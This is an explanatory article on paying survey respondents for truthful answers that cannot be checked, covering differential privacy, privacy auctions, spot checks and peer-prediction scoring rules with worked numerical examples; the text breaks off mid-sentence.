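# Paying for truthful answers that cannot be checked: payments, privacy and accuracy

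## The problem of paying for answers that nobody can check

People who run surveys on sensitive matters ask for facts that could harm respondents if others found out, and they often cannot check the answers. Since about 2010, economists and computer scientists have studied how to pay respondents so that they answer honestly, and how much a given level of accuracy then costs. This work combines the statistics of data privacy with mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result.

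*Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) opens with the example of a researcher who wants to know how common AIDS is among university professors. The researcher, called the collector, runs the survey, pays for answers and publishes the result. Each professor, called a respondent, holds a private bit, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the collector wants to know the share of ones. The data are non-verifiable because the collector has no record or test to check the answers against.

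The professors owe the researcher nothing, so some will decline. Others will take part and lie. Survey statisticians have long distinguished these two problems. Warner used the terms refusal bias and response bias in *Randomized Response* (1965).

### Why a flat fee fails

Suppose 50 of 1,000 professors have the disease, a true share of 5 percent. (These figures and the dollar amounts below are only illustrative.) The researcher offers $20 for an answer. A professor accepts if $20 outweighs what she expects to lose if her answer leaks, and that loss probably depends on the answer. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011) remark in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* that it is reasonable to suppose people value privacy more when they have something to hide. If 90 percent of the healthy professors accept but only 40 percent of the sick ones do, the researcher hears from 855 healthy and 20 sick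 professors and estimates the share at 2.3 percent, less than half the true figure. Surveying ten times as many professors on the same terms would give the same wrong estimate. Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, call this selection bias and observe that earlier work on data privacy had hidden it by assuming that some small incentive would persuade everyone to take part.

A fee of $200 would bring in more people, but it would not make them more honest, because a "no" earns $200 just as a "yes" does. If all 50 sick professors now take part and 30 of them answer "no", the estimate is 2 percent, even with full participation. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) makes the same point about people who rate products. When payment does not depend on the report, a rater earns the same whatever she says, so honesty is no better for her than any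 other choice, and even a slight reason to hide the truth makes it worse. The larger fee may also hide the error, because the researcher can count the professors who turn down $20 but not those who take $200 and lie.

Ghosh and colleagues point out that no finite payment can secure honest answers from everyone if the losses people fear have no upper limit. Their scheme is therefore designed to get honest answers from all but a small share of the population, and it pays for each report according to how well it predicts what other people say.

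### Mechanisms, equilibria and the right to stay out

A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns reports into a published statistic and a payment for each respondent. If four professors report 1, 0, 0 and 0, the flat-fee mechanism publishes 25 percent and pays each of them $20. A mechanism may also be partly random, so that the same reports can lead to different results, and it must also cover people who decline.

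The theory assumes that each respondent tries to maximize her average gain, which is her payment minus her privacy cost. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only her own. A professor knows her own bit but has only probabilities for everyone else's, so the theory uses the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which she averages over the bits the others may have. Suppose that, when everyone else is honest, a sick professor earns an average of $12 for a true "yes" and $9 for a false "no". Answering "yes" costs her up to $2 in privacy, and answering "no" costs her nothing. Honesty then leaves her with at least $10, compared with $9 for lying. If the lie earned $11 instead, she might well lie.

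A truthful equilibrium is one in which honest reporting is each respondent's best choice as long as the others report honestly. The calculation above was based on the assumption that the other professors report honestly. A respondent who expects them to lie may have good reason to lie too.

Individual rationality requires that taking part honestly leave a respondent no worse off than staying out. A professor with a privacy cost of $2 gains $10 from a payment of $12, but she would decline a payment of $1 because it would leave her $1 worse off. Ghosh and Roth impose the requirement on every possible outcome of the mechanism's coin tosses, while a weaker version requires only that respondents break even on average.

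### Putting a price on privacy

All this presupposes that a privacy cost is a quantity, and hence that there is some measure of how much a published result gives away. Differential privacy supplies one. Let b and b′ be two lists of reports that differ in one person's entry, and let M be the mechanism. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(b′) ∈ S].

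With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so an outcome that has a 20 percent chance if a professor reports "no" has at most a 22.1 percent chance if she reports "yes".

A smaller ε means more privacy, and at ε = 0 the outcome does not depend on her report. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes the guarantee as a limit on how certain an attacker can become about a target, so someone who starts out 50 percent certain can reach at most 75 percent. That limit corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. At ε = 0.1, the limit for the same attacker would be 52.5 percent.

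The guarantee also covers anything that follows from the published result, because a decision based on the result alone cannot distinguish the two cases any better than the result does. Ghosh and Roth give the examples of a sales call during dinner and a refusal of health insurance, each of which can become more likely by at most a factor of e^ε. They reason that if the probability of every future event changes by at most that factor, a person's expected future welfare changes by at most a fraction e^ε − 1 of its level, which is close to ε when ε is small. Her loss is then roughly proportional to ε, which suggests writing it as c·ε, where the privacy cost coefficient c is her loss in money per unit of ε. A professor with c = $20 loses about $2 at ε = 0.1 and about $1 at ε = 0.05.

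Ghosh and Roth often take the cost to be exactly c·ε. Ghosh and colleagues follow Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky in making the much weaker assumption that it is at most c·ε (stricter models of privacy cost can reduce the payments further). The collector then needs to know only a ceiling on the harm to a professor, not how she would feel about each possible result. But the ceiling can be high, since someone with a career at stake might have a c of $100,000 and could lose up to $10,000 at ε = 0.1.

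To reach a chosen ε, the collector can add random noise to the count of "yes" answers. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, uses noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale 1/ε, whose density is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). Changing one report moves the count by one, and the densities at two points one unit apart differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 0.1 the scale is 10 people, and the noise stays within 30 people of zero about 95 percent of the time. An error of 30 people is 3 percentage points among 1,000 respondents, which is large if the true share is 5 percent, but only 0.03 points among 100,000.

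Because the noise does not grow with the population, a large survey can offer far more privacy than a small one. For a given population, the collector faces a trade-off that Ghosh and colleagues name as one of their two main obstacles. Adding noise directly makes the published figure less accurate, but it also reduces everyone's loss of privacy, which brings in more honest respondents and improves accuracy.

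Differential privacy cannot make people honest by itself. It leaves the outcome almost unaffected by any one report, so a respondent who cares only about the outcome has almost nothing to gain from lying. Pai and Roth (2013) explain in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* that she also has almost nothing to gain from telling the truth, because every possible report is nearly as good as every other. The payment therefore has to give her a reason to be honest. It can do so only if it varies with her own report, so Ghosh and colleagues use joint differential privacy, a variant that protects everything other people can see but does not cover her own payment.

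### Where the noise enters

A collector who publishes only the overall share still needs to add noise, because an exact share cannot be differentially private. If 50 of 1,000 professors report "yes", the share is 5.0 percent, and if one more does, it is 5.1 percent. The outcome "5.1 percent" has probability zero in the first case and one in the second, so no finite factor e^ε can bound their ratio. Anyone who already knows the other 999 answers can work out the last. Rounding to whole percentages does not solve this, since a single report can still raise the count from 54 to 55 and the published figure from 5 to 6 percent. Any rule without randomness has such a jump somewhere, unless it publishes the same figure whatever people say.

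In randomised response, the respondent adds noise to her answer before the collector sees it. Warner used a spinner that points to "A" with probability p and to "B" otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the group she belongs to, so her answer doesn't prove which group that is. If p = 0.75 and 5 percent of respondents belong to group A, 27.5 percent will say "yes" on average. The collector doubles that figure and subtracts 50 percentage points to recover the 5 percent.

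The spinner makes the estimate less precise. For a true share of one half, Warner calculated that an estimate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points takes about 400 interviews with this spinner, compared with about 100 direct interviews in which everyone tells the truth. He left it to experiments to find out whether people would follow the spinner's instructions.

If the respondents trust the collector, they can report their true bits, and the collector can add noise to the total. This adds far less error than Warner's spinner does. The spinner makes a given answer three times as likely from one group as from the other, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. In a sample of 400, the spinner alone adds an error with a standard deviation of about 17 people, whereas Laplace noise on the total adds about 1.3 people for the same ε. Trust is necessary because the collector now holds everyone's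 real answer. Ghosh and colleagues assume that respondents accept this and worry only about one another and outsiders.

The remaining option is to add no noise at all. In the basic scheme of Miller and colleagues, raters report what they observed to a center, which then shows every report to the other raters. Each rater's payment depends on her own report and that of one other person. This may be harmless for restaurant reviews, but in the AIDS survey, even if the collector kept the reports secret, a professor who knew the payment rule could work out a colleague's answer from her own payment.

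*The Value of Privacy* (Wang, Ying and Zhang, 2016), which studies a collector whom nobody trusts, describes the aim of the work on trusted collectors as truthful reporting "without adding any noise". This means that respondents report their true data without adding noise to it. The collector can still add noise to the total before publishing it, as in the mechanism of Ghosh and colleagues.

### Origins

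The ideas behind these payments developed over half a century, mostly for other purposes. Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for interviews in which people would rather not confide in a stranger. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the journal version of a method they named peer prediction, which they designed for product ratings and academic reviewing. A year later Dwork and colleagues introduced what is now called differential privacy, under the name ε-indistinguishability. Ghosh and Roth, in a paper posted in 2010 and published in 2011, were the first to treat differential privacy as something a collector could buy, using an auction. In their model, an institution such as a hospital already holds the private bits, so people can lie about how much they value their privacy but not about their health. Ghosh, Ligett, Roth and Schoenebeck removed that assumption in 2014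 by combining peer prediction with Laplace noise.

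## Deciding whether answers can be checked, and what follows if they can

Before choosing a payment rule, a collector should find out whether a medical record, blood test or other evidence could expose a false answer. If a hospital already holds the professors' diagnoses, a professor can refuse access to her file, but she can misstate only her privacy cost. The collector can then use an auction to buy the data, since its quality is known and only the professors' privacy costs are hidden.

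### An auction for data already on record

In Ghosh and Roth's auction, each of n respondents reports her privacy cost coefficient c. The collector buys the bits of the k respondents who report the lowest c and ignores the other bits. The published count is the number of ones among the k purchased bits, plus 1/2 for each of the n − k other respondents, plus Laplace noise with scale n − k. Everyone who sells has an ε of 1/(n − k), and everyone else has an ε of zero.

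Buying from the cheapest sellers looks like a recipe for selection bias, since sick professors probably ask for more. The auction limits the bias by leaving out very few people. If the collector buys from 980 of 1,000 professors, the half-person guesses for the other 20 are wrong by at most 10 people in total, even if all 20 are sick. The noise stays within 22 people of zero with probability two-thirds. The published count is then within 32 of the true one, and each seller has an ε of 0.05. (Ghosh and Roth prove that any accurate mechanism has to buy some privacy from nearly everyone.)

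A group of five is far too small for a useful estimate, but it shows how the payments work. Suppose the collector wants an accuracy that requires three of the five bits, which means ε = 1/2.

| Respondent | c | Loss at ε = 1/2 | Loss at ε = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | $2 | $1.33 |
| B | $8 | $4 | $2.67 |
| C | $12 | $6 | $4 |
| D | $20 | $10 | $6.67 |
| E | $60 | $30 | $20 |

The collector buys from A, B and C and pays each of them $10, the loss D would have suffered, for a total of $30. C cannot gain by claiming a loss of $9 instead of $6, because her payment is D's figure either way, and if she claimed more than $10 she would lose the sale. D could make a sale by claiming less than $6, but would then be paid only C's $6 for a loss of $10. Claiming the true loss is therefore each person's best choice whatever the others do, which is a stronger property than a truthful equilibrium.

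With a fixed budget, the collector buys from as many people as an equal split of the money can compensate. Buying from more people reduces the noise but raises ε, so each seller's loss is larger. A budget of $24 gives three sellers $8 each, which covers C's loss of $6. Four sellers would get $6 each at ε = 1, where D's loss is $20, so the collector buys from only three. With a budget of $12, three sellers would get $4 each, which is too little for C, so the collector buys from A and B at ε = 1/3. The rule pays each seller an equal share of the budget or the loss of the next person in line, whichever is smaller. An equal share here is $6, but C's loss at ε = 1/3 is $4, so A and B get $4 each and the survey costs $8.

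Among truthful auctions that pay every seller the same price for the same ε, the fixed-accuracy version is the cheapest way to buy a given number of bits, and the fixed-budget version gets the most accuracy for a given sum.

### When the asking price gives the answer away

The auction compensates people for the use of their bits, but not for what their asking prices reveal. Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who values her privacy much more after visiting an oncologist. If D does the same and raises her c from $20 to $100, E's price becomes the fourth lowest. The collector now pays A, B and C $30 each, so the total bill rises from $30 to $90. Anyone who sees the bill can tell something has changed, but D receives nothing for what this reveals.

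Ghosh and Roth prove that a collector cannot protect the asking prices too, and compensate people for them, if c can be arbitrarily high. In that case, no individually rational mechanism that asks people for their costs can guarantee an error smaller than half the population while paying a finite amount. A collector could achieve an error of half the population without asking anyone, by always publishing n/2.

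The proof starts from the case where, for some group of n respondents, the published count falls below n/2 at least half the time. (Otherwise, the same argument works in reverse.) If every private bit were 1 instead, an accurate mechanism would have to publish a count above n/2 with probability at least 2/3. Under differential privacy, changing everyone's data can multiply a probability by at most e raised to the sum of the respondents' ε's. The probability of a count above n/2 has to rise from at most 1/2 to at least 2/3, so that sum must be at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

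Individual rationality then sets a minimum total payment. If every respondent has a c of at least $1 million, the collector must pay at least $288,000 in total, however the coin tosses come out.

The last step uses differential privacy, which must now also cover the asking prices, and outsiders can see the total bill. An outcome that has probability zero for one group of respondents must have probability zero for every other group, because zero times any e^ε is still zero. The bill therefore cannot fall below $288,000, even for people who would give up their privacy for a few dollars. The same argument works if $1 million is replaced with $1 billion or any larger sum, so the collector could not pay enough with any finite amount.

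Capping c would avoid the theorem, but people with higher costs would then stay out. As Ghosh and Roth acknowledge, this would bring back the bias the auction was supposed to remove, and the collector could not measure it.

The proof assumes that outsiders see the total bill and that the definition of privacy does not let an outcome go from probability zero to even a tiny positive probability. Changing these assumptions does not help the designer. Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, proved a version that holds even if outsiders see only the published count, and that allows for looser definitions of privacy. It does require that people who don't care about privacy have no reason to pretend that they do. Without that requirement, the collector could ask each person for c and pay them c·ε, but everyone would exaggerate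 their c.

The argument starts from a population in which nobody cares about privacy and every bit is 0. Suppose one person, Ann, changes so that her bit is 1 and her c is enormous. The collector cannot pay Ann more than an indifferent person with the same bit, because indifferent people would then claim an enormous c too. This payment is finite, so it cannot cover Ann's loss if the published count depends noticeably on her data. Individual rationality therefore requires that the count hardly change. Now suppose Ann becomes indifferent again while her bit stays at 1. The count again hardly changes, for the same reason. Repeating both steps for each person turns a population of all zeros into one of all ones in 2n steps. Each step shifts the probabilities by less than 1/(6n), so the total shift is less than 1/3, which is too little for an accurate count. Because the mechanism has to be acceptable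 to people who care about privacy, it cannot be accurate for both populations, even though nobody in either one does.

### Ways around the impossibility

*Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) assumes that the collector knows how costs are distributed among the sick and among the healthy. Suppose 80 percent of healthy professors have a c below $20, and 80 percent of sick ones have a c below $100. At ε = 0.1, the collector offers everyone the same contract, which pays an average of $2 if the record shows no disease and $10 if it does. In each group 80 percent accept, so accepting reveals nothing about a person's health. The collector counts the sick people who accepted, adds noise and divides by 0.8. With 50 sick professors among 1,000, the estimate is within about 31 people of the truth with probability at least two-thirds,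 by Fleischer and Lyu's bound.

Both accuracy and privacy depend on those percentages. If only 60 percent of the sick accept, the collector will count 30 of them on average and estimate 37.5 instead of 50, and a refusal becomes a sign of illness. A less obvious drawback is that the payments also contain noise, so that the amount does not reveal the diagnosis. In this example the noise has a scale of $80. Under the payment formula, people who accept would break even on average, but nearly half of them would end up owing the collector money.

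In *Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012), the collector needs no such knowledge. The collector stands on a street corner, stops passers-by at random and makes each one a single offer. If too few accept, the collector raises the price by a fixed percentage and starts again with new people. Once nearly everyone accepts, the collector estimates the share from the last round alone. To keep the error within 10 percentage points with probability two-thirds, the procedure calls for 10,000 people in the first round and an acceptance rate of about 99 percent, though Ligett and Roth did not try to optimize these numbers.

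The people who refuse lose privacy as a result. Their refusals affect how high the price goes, which outsiders can see, and if mostly sick people refuse, a refusal reveals something about the person's health. They receive nothing for that loss and could not avoid being asked. Ligett and Roth accept this as a relaxed form of individual rationality and call the first half of the procedure the Harassment Mechanism. They also had to change the model of privacy costs. If a person's loss depended only on the ε of the whole survey, she would suffer it whether or not she accepted, so she would accept any positive price. Ligett and Roth assume instead that people who refuse lose nothing when the collector later analyzes the answers of those who accepted.

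With some questions, only one answer is embarrassing, and Nissim and colleagues use this to get around their own theorem. The collector divides a budget equally among the participants. If a person's share is at least twice her possible privacy loss, she receives it and her bit enters the count. The collector pays the others nothing and counts them as 0, the harmless answer. With $10,000 for 1,000 professors and ε = 0.1, the share is $10 and the limit on c is $50. A sick professor with a c of $500 is counted as 0, as she would be if she were healthy, so her illness doesn't affect the published figure and she loses nothing.

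Nobody is worse off for taking part, however high her c, but the method undercounts. If 15 of the 50 sick professors are above the limit, the expected figure is 3.5 percent instead of 5. A larger budget would raise the limit, but Nissim and colleagues prove that no way of adjusting the budget to people's stated costs can give an accurate count for every population. The method is also unsuitable where either answer might be embarrassing, as with a vote, or where people want to keep a high c itself private.

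### Checking only some of the data

Often a check is possible but imperfect, or too expensive to apply to everyone. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) studies a buyer who chooses among several suppliers and can judge the data's quality only after delivery. Each supplier states a price per sample and the variance of its data, where a lower variance means better data. The supplier with the lowest price multiplied by variance wins, and the second-lowest figure sets the payment. Suppose that second-lowest figure is 100 and the buyer's preferences imply a total payment of $10,000. A winner who truthfully states a variance of 25 delivers 2,500 samples at $4 each. The same supplier could claim a variance of 16, deliver only 1,600 samples at $6.25 each and still receive $10,000.

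To discourage this, the buyer estimates the variance from the delivered data and pays nothing if the estimate is higher than the claim. If the estimate were perfect, honesty would be each supplier's best choice whatever the others did. With a noisy estimate, suppliers may still misreport a little, but Hu and colleagues prove that an almost honest report comes close to the best a supplier can do, and that the remaining distortion shrinks as the buyer purchases more data. Under common assumptions about the test's errors, the bound on this distortion shrinks like √(log N / N), where N is the scale of the purchase. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples reduces the bound by a factor of almost eight.

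In their simulations, which used human labels for images, a lenient test led suppliers to state their quality more accurately than a strict one did. A strict test that compares a supplier's claim with the raw estimate can fail honest suppliers about half the time, so suppliers protect themselves by understating their quality. Such tests could help a collector who buys thousands of records from a clinic or a survey company, but not one who buys from a single professor, who has only one bit to sell and so provides no sample to test.

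With individuals, the collector can instead check a few people at random. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyzes a course in which students grade one another's essays. With some probability, a teaching assistant grades the same essay, and the student's reward depends on whether the two grades agree. Otherwise the student receives a fixed reward. If the checks are frequent enough, each student does best by grading carefully and honestly whatever other students do, because their behavior doesn't affect that student's reward.

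In the AIDS survey, suppose that a false "no" saves a sick professor $2 in privacy costs. If the collector tests 5 percent of respondents and pays a bonus when the answer matches the test, a $40 bonus makes the lie cost $2 on average, which cancels the gain. If the test is wrong 5 percent of the time, the bonus has to be about $44. For 1,000 respondents, this means 50 blood tests and roughly $2,000 in bonuses, plus whatever it takes to get people to participate. But a professor whose career is at stake might save $10,000 by lying, and would need a bonus of $200,000. People who want to hide their condition may also refuse the blood test.

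Gao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of schemes, rewarding unchecked answers for agreeing with other people's answers does not reduce the number of checks the collector needs. Students grading essays can base their grades on something that takes no effort to notice, such as length, and still agree with one another. The checks then have to outweigh what students gain from this shortcut. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) restates the theorem as a comparison of two minimum checking rates, for cases where everyone would earn more by shirking than by working honestly if there were no checks. The rate needed to make honest work better for everyone in the combined scheme is never lower than the rate needed to make honesty the best choice under spot checks alone. Gao and colleagues exclude schemes that require knowing how the answers are distributed, including the original peer prediction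 of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser.

### When no check exists

If answers cannot be checked, a respondent can misstate her bit as well as her costs. In the five-person auction, C receives $10 whether her bit is 0 or 1, so she would be paid the same for reporting a false one. Fleischer and Lyu's contract even rewards some lies, because a healthy professor could claim to be sick and collect an average of $10 instead of $2. Ghosh and Roth left open the case of bits that cannot be checked.

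In the mechanism that Ghosh and colleagues later designed for this case, respondents report their bits but not their costs. A respondent uses her c only in private, to decide whether to take part and whether to tell the truth. She doesn't state an asking price, so none can leak through the published figure or other people's payments. Her own payment has to stay confidential, though, because anyone who saw her accept $10 would learn that her costs were below $10.

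This only partly avoids the impossibility, because a fixed payment still cannot cover the loss of someone with a very large c if the published count depends noticeably on her data. Ghosh and colleagues therefore settle for honest answers from all but a small share of respondents. The only evidence the collector can use to reward those answers is what other respondents report.

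## Scoring a report against other people's reports

A respondent learns something about other people's bits from her own private bit, and a collector who cannot check her answer can pay her for that information. The payment rule comes from weather forecasting, where everyone can see the next day whether it rained.

### Paying for a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 percent, and her employer wants to pay her in a way that makes her say so. Paying her in proportion to the probability she assigned to whatever happened would give her a reason to exaggerate. If she states 70 percent, she gets $0.70 if it rains and $0.30 if it doesn't, or $0.58 on average. Stating 100 percent would earn her $0.70 on average.

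A proper scoring rule is a payment that is highest on average when the forecaster states her real belief. One of the best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In the form that Ghosh and colleagues use, a forecast q earns

- 1 − 2(1 − q)² if the event happens,
- 1 − 2q² if it does not.

If the forecaster believes that the probability is p, her expected payment is

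p[1 − 2(1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − 2q²] = 1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(p − q)².

She controls only q, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so she does best by stating her real belief. With p = 0.7, an honest forecast earns an average of 0.58 and a forecast of 100 percent earns 0.40.

The collector can multiply every payment by the same positive number, or add the same sum to each, without changing which forecast is best. Miller and colleagues choose a multiplier large enough to outweigh anything a person might gain by misreporting.

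### Another person's report as the event

In peer prediction, the event being forecast is another respondent's report. The collector asks each respondent only for her bit, pairs her with a randomly chosen colleague, and makes the forecast for her. If she reports "yes", the forecast is p1, the probability that a colleague has the disease given that she has it. If she reports "no", the forecast is p0, the same probability given that she doesn't. The collector then scores the forecast against the colleague's report.

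This works only if p1 and p0 differ, and they differ only if people are unsure how common the disease is. A sick professor knows of one case, her own, so she should think the disease is somewhat more common than a healthy professor does.

Suppose the collector and the respondents initially consider every prevalence between 0 and 1 equally likely. A respondent who has the disease should give more weight to high prevalences, because they make her own illness more likely. By Bayes' rule, the density of the prevalence θ changes from 1 to 2θ, and its mean is the integral of 2θ² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. So p1 = 2/3, and by symmetry p0 = 1/3. With a multiplier of $9, the Brier score gives these payments:

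| Her report | Colleague reports "yes" | Colleague reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (forecast 2/3) | $7 | $1 |
| "No" (forecast 1/3) | $1 | $7 |

If her colleague is honest, a sick respondent expects a "yes" from him with probability 2/3. An honest "yes" then earns her 2/3 × $7 + 1/3 × $1 = $5 on average, while a false "no" earns 2/3 × $1 + 1/3 × $7 = $3. A healthy respondent likewise expects $5 from an honest "no" and $3 from a false "yes", so lying costs either respondent $2 on average.

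This table rewards simple agreement only because the prior is symmetric. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are good and satisfy 85 percent of users, and the other half satisfy 45 percent. A dissatisfied user still thinks there is a 54 percent chance that the next user was satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead her to hide her bad experience. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, her honest report has an expected score of −0.69, and a false one has −0.75.

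The problem is worse for a rare disease. Suppose a sick professor thinks that 2 in 21 of her colleagues have it, and a healthy one thinks that 1 in 21 do. Even the sick professor expects a colleague to answer "no" about 90 percent of the time, so a fixed reward for agreement would lead her to lie.

The Brier score corrects for this by paying much more for agreement on the rare answer. With a multiplier of $441, a professor earns $78 if she and her colleague both say "yes", $6 if both say "no", and nothing if they disagree. (These figures leave out a sum that depends only on the colleague's report, which she cannot influence.) Lying again costs her $2 on average. A sick professor earns an average of $7.43 for an honest "yes" and $5.43 for a false "no", while a healthy one earns $5.71 for an honest "no" and $3.71 for a false "yes".

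### The posterior gap

Lying replaces one forecast with the other, so it lowers the expected payment by 2Δ² times the multiplier, where Δ = p1 − p0 is the posterior gap.

A common way to describe beliefs about a prevalence is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Learning that one person has the disease multiplies the density by θ, which turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b). Learning that one person doesn't have it turns it into Beta(a, b + 1). The two forecasts are therefore

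p1 = (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) and p0 = a/(a + b + 1),

and subtracting one from the other gives

Δ = 1/(a + b + 1).

The sum a + b acts like the number of people whose health everyone already knows. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), with Δ = 1/3, and the professors' prior is Beta(1, 19), with Δ = 1/21. The last column of this table gives the multiplier at which a lie costs $2.

| Prior | Mean prevalence | Standard deviation | Δ | Multiplier |
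|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 28.9 points | 1/3 | $9 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 4.8 points | 1/21 | $441 |
| Beta(5, 95) | 5% | 2.2 points | 1/101 | $10,201 |
| Beta(50, 950) | 5% | 0.7 points | 1/1001 | $1,002,001 |

For any prior with mean m, Δ is the variance of the prevalence divided by m(1 − m). If everyone knows the prevalence exactly, the variance is zero and so is Δ. A sick professor and a healthy one then make the same forecast about a colleague, so the collector has to pay them the same whatever they report, and peer prediction cannot reward them for telling the truth.

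Miller and colleagues call the link between one person's information and another's stochastic relevance. They show that when a product's quality is uncertain, the link is missing only by coincidence. This result helps less in a survey of a well-studied disease, where Δ may be positive but tiny. The collector also should not publish results while the survey is running, because each published answer adds one to a + b and so reduces Δ. Even with a uniform prior, Δ would fall from 1/3 to 1/101 after 98 honest answers were published.

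### What the collector has to assume

The method requires a common prior: respondents must start from the same beliefs about the prevalence, and the collector must know those beliefs. Otherwise p1 and p0 will not match what respondents think. Because the Brier score penalizes the squared distance between forecast and belief, a respondent does best by choosing the forecast closer to her own. The professors' forecasts are 9.5 and 4.8 percent, with a midpoint of 7.1 percent. A sick professor who thinks that only 6 percent of her colleagues are ill would earn more by answering "no", and a healthy campus doctor who thinks that 10 percent are would earn more by answering "yes". Truthful answers still earn the most if the forecasts differ from respondents' beliefs by less than half of Δ, which here is 2.4 percentage points.

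Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, by counting how many earlier products pleased 10 percent of their users, how many pleased 20 percent, and so on. A health researcher could similarly use the rates found at other universities, but the prior would be wrong if people lied in those surveys. Another suggestion is to ask people for their prior beliefs, preferably before they try the product. This is harder in a health survey, because a professor who knows her diagnosis cannot be sure what she would have believed without it.

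The calculations also assume that respondents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payment. A cautious respondent might lie if lying made the payment less variable. If the collector knows how a respondent values money, the collector can adjust the payments to account for this. If not, the collector can pay in lottery tickets. In the first example, a 70 percent chance of a $10 prize would replace the $7, and a 10 percent chance would replace the $1. An honest respondent would then win the prize half the time and a lying one 30 percent of the time, so anyone who wants the prize and maximizes expected utility should prefer honesty. The collector can also score each report against those of many colleagues and pay the average. This removes the luck of being paired with an unusual colleague but not the uncertainty about the prevalence.

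The remaining assumption is that the colleague is honest. Honesty is an equilibrium because it is each person's best response when the others are honest, but the same payments can also support a pooling equilibrium, in which everyone answers "no" whatever the truth.

Of the three assumptions, researchers have worked hardest to remove the known prior. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 payment rules for answers that nobody can check. Many replace the collector's knowledge of the prior with extra information from respondents, either predictions or answers to more questions.

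### Asking for a prediction as well

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, consists of two questions. A professor says whether she has the disease and also predicts what share of the others will say "yes". Her score has two parts:

ln(x / y) + [s ln(q / s) + (1 − s) ln((1 − q) / (1 − s))].

Here x is the share of respondents who gave her answer, and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. In the second part, s is the actual share of "yes" answers and q is her prediction of it. This part is a proper scoring rule for her prediction, with a maximum of zero when q = s. The collector can adjust its weight.

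The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 60 percent of respondents answer "yes", and the geometric means of their predictions are 50.5 percent for "yes" and 44 percent for "no". (Geometric means need not sum to 100 percent.) Those who said "yes" score ln(0.60/0.505), or about 0.17, and those who said "no" score ln(0.40/0.44), or about −0.10.

In this survey, the healthy respondents would have scored higher by lying. They could not have known that beforehand, because healthy people expect fewer sick colleagues than sick people do. Someone with the disease expects "yes" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average respondent predicts, and someone without it expects the same of "no". Under the uniform prior, in a large survey where everyone else is honest, a true answer scores on average 0.77 higher than a false one, whether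 the truth is "yes" or "no".

The collector no longer has to know the prior, but Prelec's proof still requires that respondents share one. The collector can test this using the predictions, because respondents who share a prior and give the same answer should make the same prediction. Lehmann found no study that reported running this test, and notes that people in published datasets often start from very different beliefs.

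The rule also needs a large group, because the shares are too rough with only a few people. Peer prediction works with three, and so does a version of the rule that later researchers found for yes-or-no questions.

The Truth Serum can be used for a single sensitive question, but the prediction is sensitive too. If sick professors predict 9.5 percent and healthy ones predict 4.8 percent, a prediction reveals the diagnosis as surely as the answer does. A collector who adds noise to protect the answers would have to protect the predictions as well.

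### Asking several questions

In multi-task methods, the collector asks each respondent several similar questions and uses the answers to estimate how often two people would agree by chance. These methods need neither a known prior nor predictions. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced the approach in 2013 for yes-or-no questions. Their rule pays two people for agreeing on the same question but subtracts a sum based on how often their answers to different questions agree. Someone who always says "no" gains nothing, because she agrees with others equally often in both comparisons. A later method, Correlated Agreement, extends this to questions with more than two answers.

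Rules of this kind can work with two questions per person, but only with assumptions about how people's answers are related. A rule that Yuqing Kong proposed in 2020 needs no such assumptions but requires four yes-or-no questions. In the simple account given by *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026), the collector splits the four questions into two pairs and compares two respondents on each pair. If each respondent gave one "yes" and one "no", the pair scores +1 when they said "yes" to the same question and −1 when they said "yes" to different questions. Otherwise it scores 0. The payment is the product of the two scores. Each score is the determinant of a two-by-two table of the answers, so the method is known as the determinant rule.

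When a respondent's true answers include one "yes" and one "no" in each pair, she earns Δ² on average by answering honestly. Otherwise, her expected payment is zero whatever she reports. Frongillo proves that honesty remains an equilibrium even if respondents see all the questions before answering any.

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, published in August 2026 by Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, shows that the minimum is four questions. The result applies to rules that use a fixed number of questions, pay zero on average when two people's answers are unrelated, and give nobody a higher average payment for distorting her answers, however the true answers are distributed. With three or fewer questions, every such rule always pays zero on average. With four or five yes-or-no questions, every such rule has the same average payment as the determinant rule, up to a multiplier, and other rules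 become possible with six.

The proof for yes-or-no questions rests on the fact that the average payment is a polynomial in the probabilities of the four possible pairs of answers, and its degree cannot exceed the number of questions. Two people's answers are unrelated exactly when

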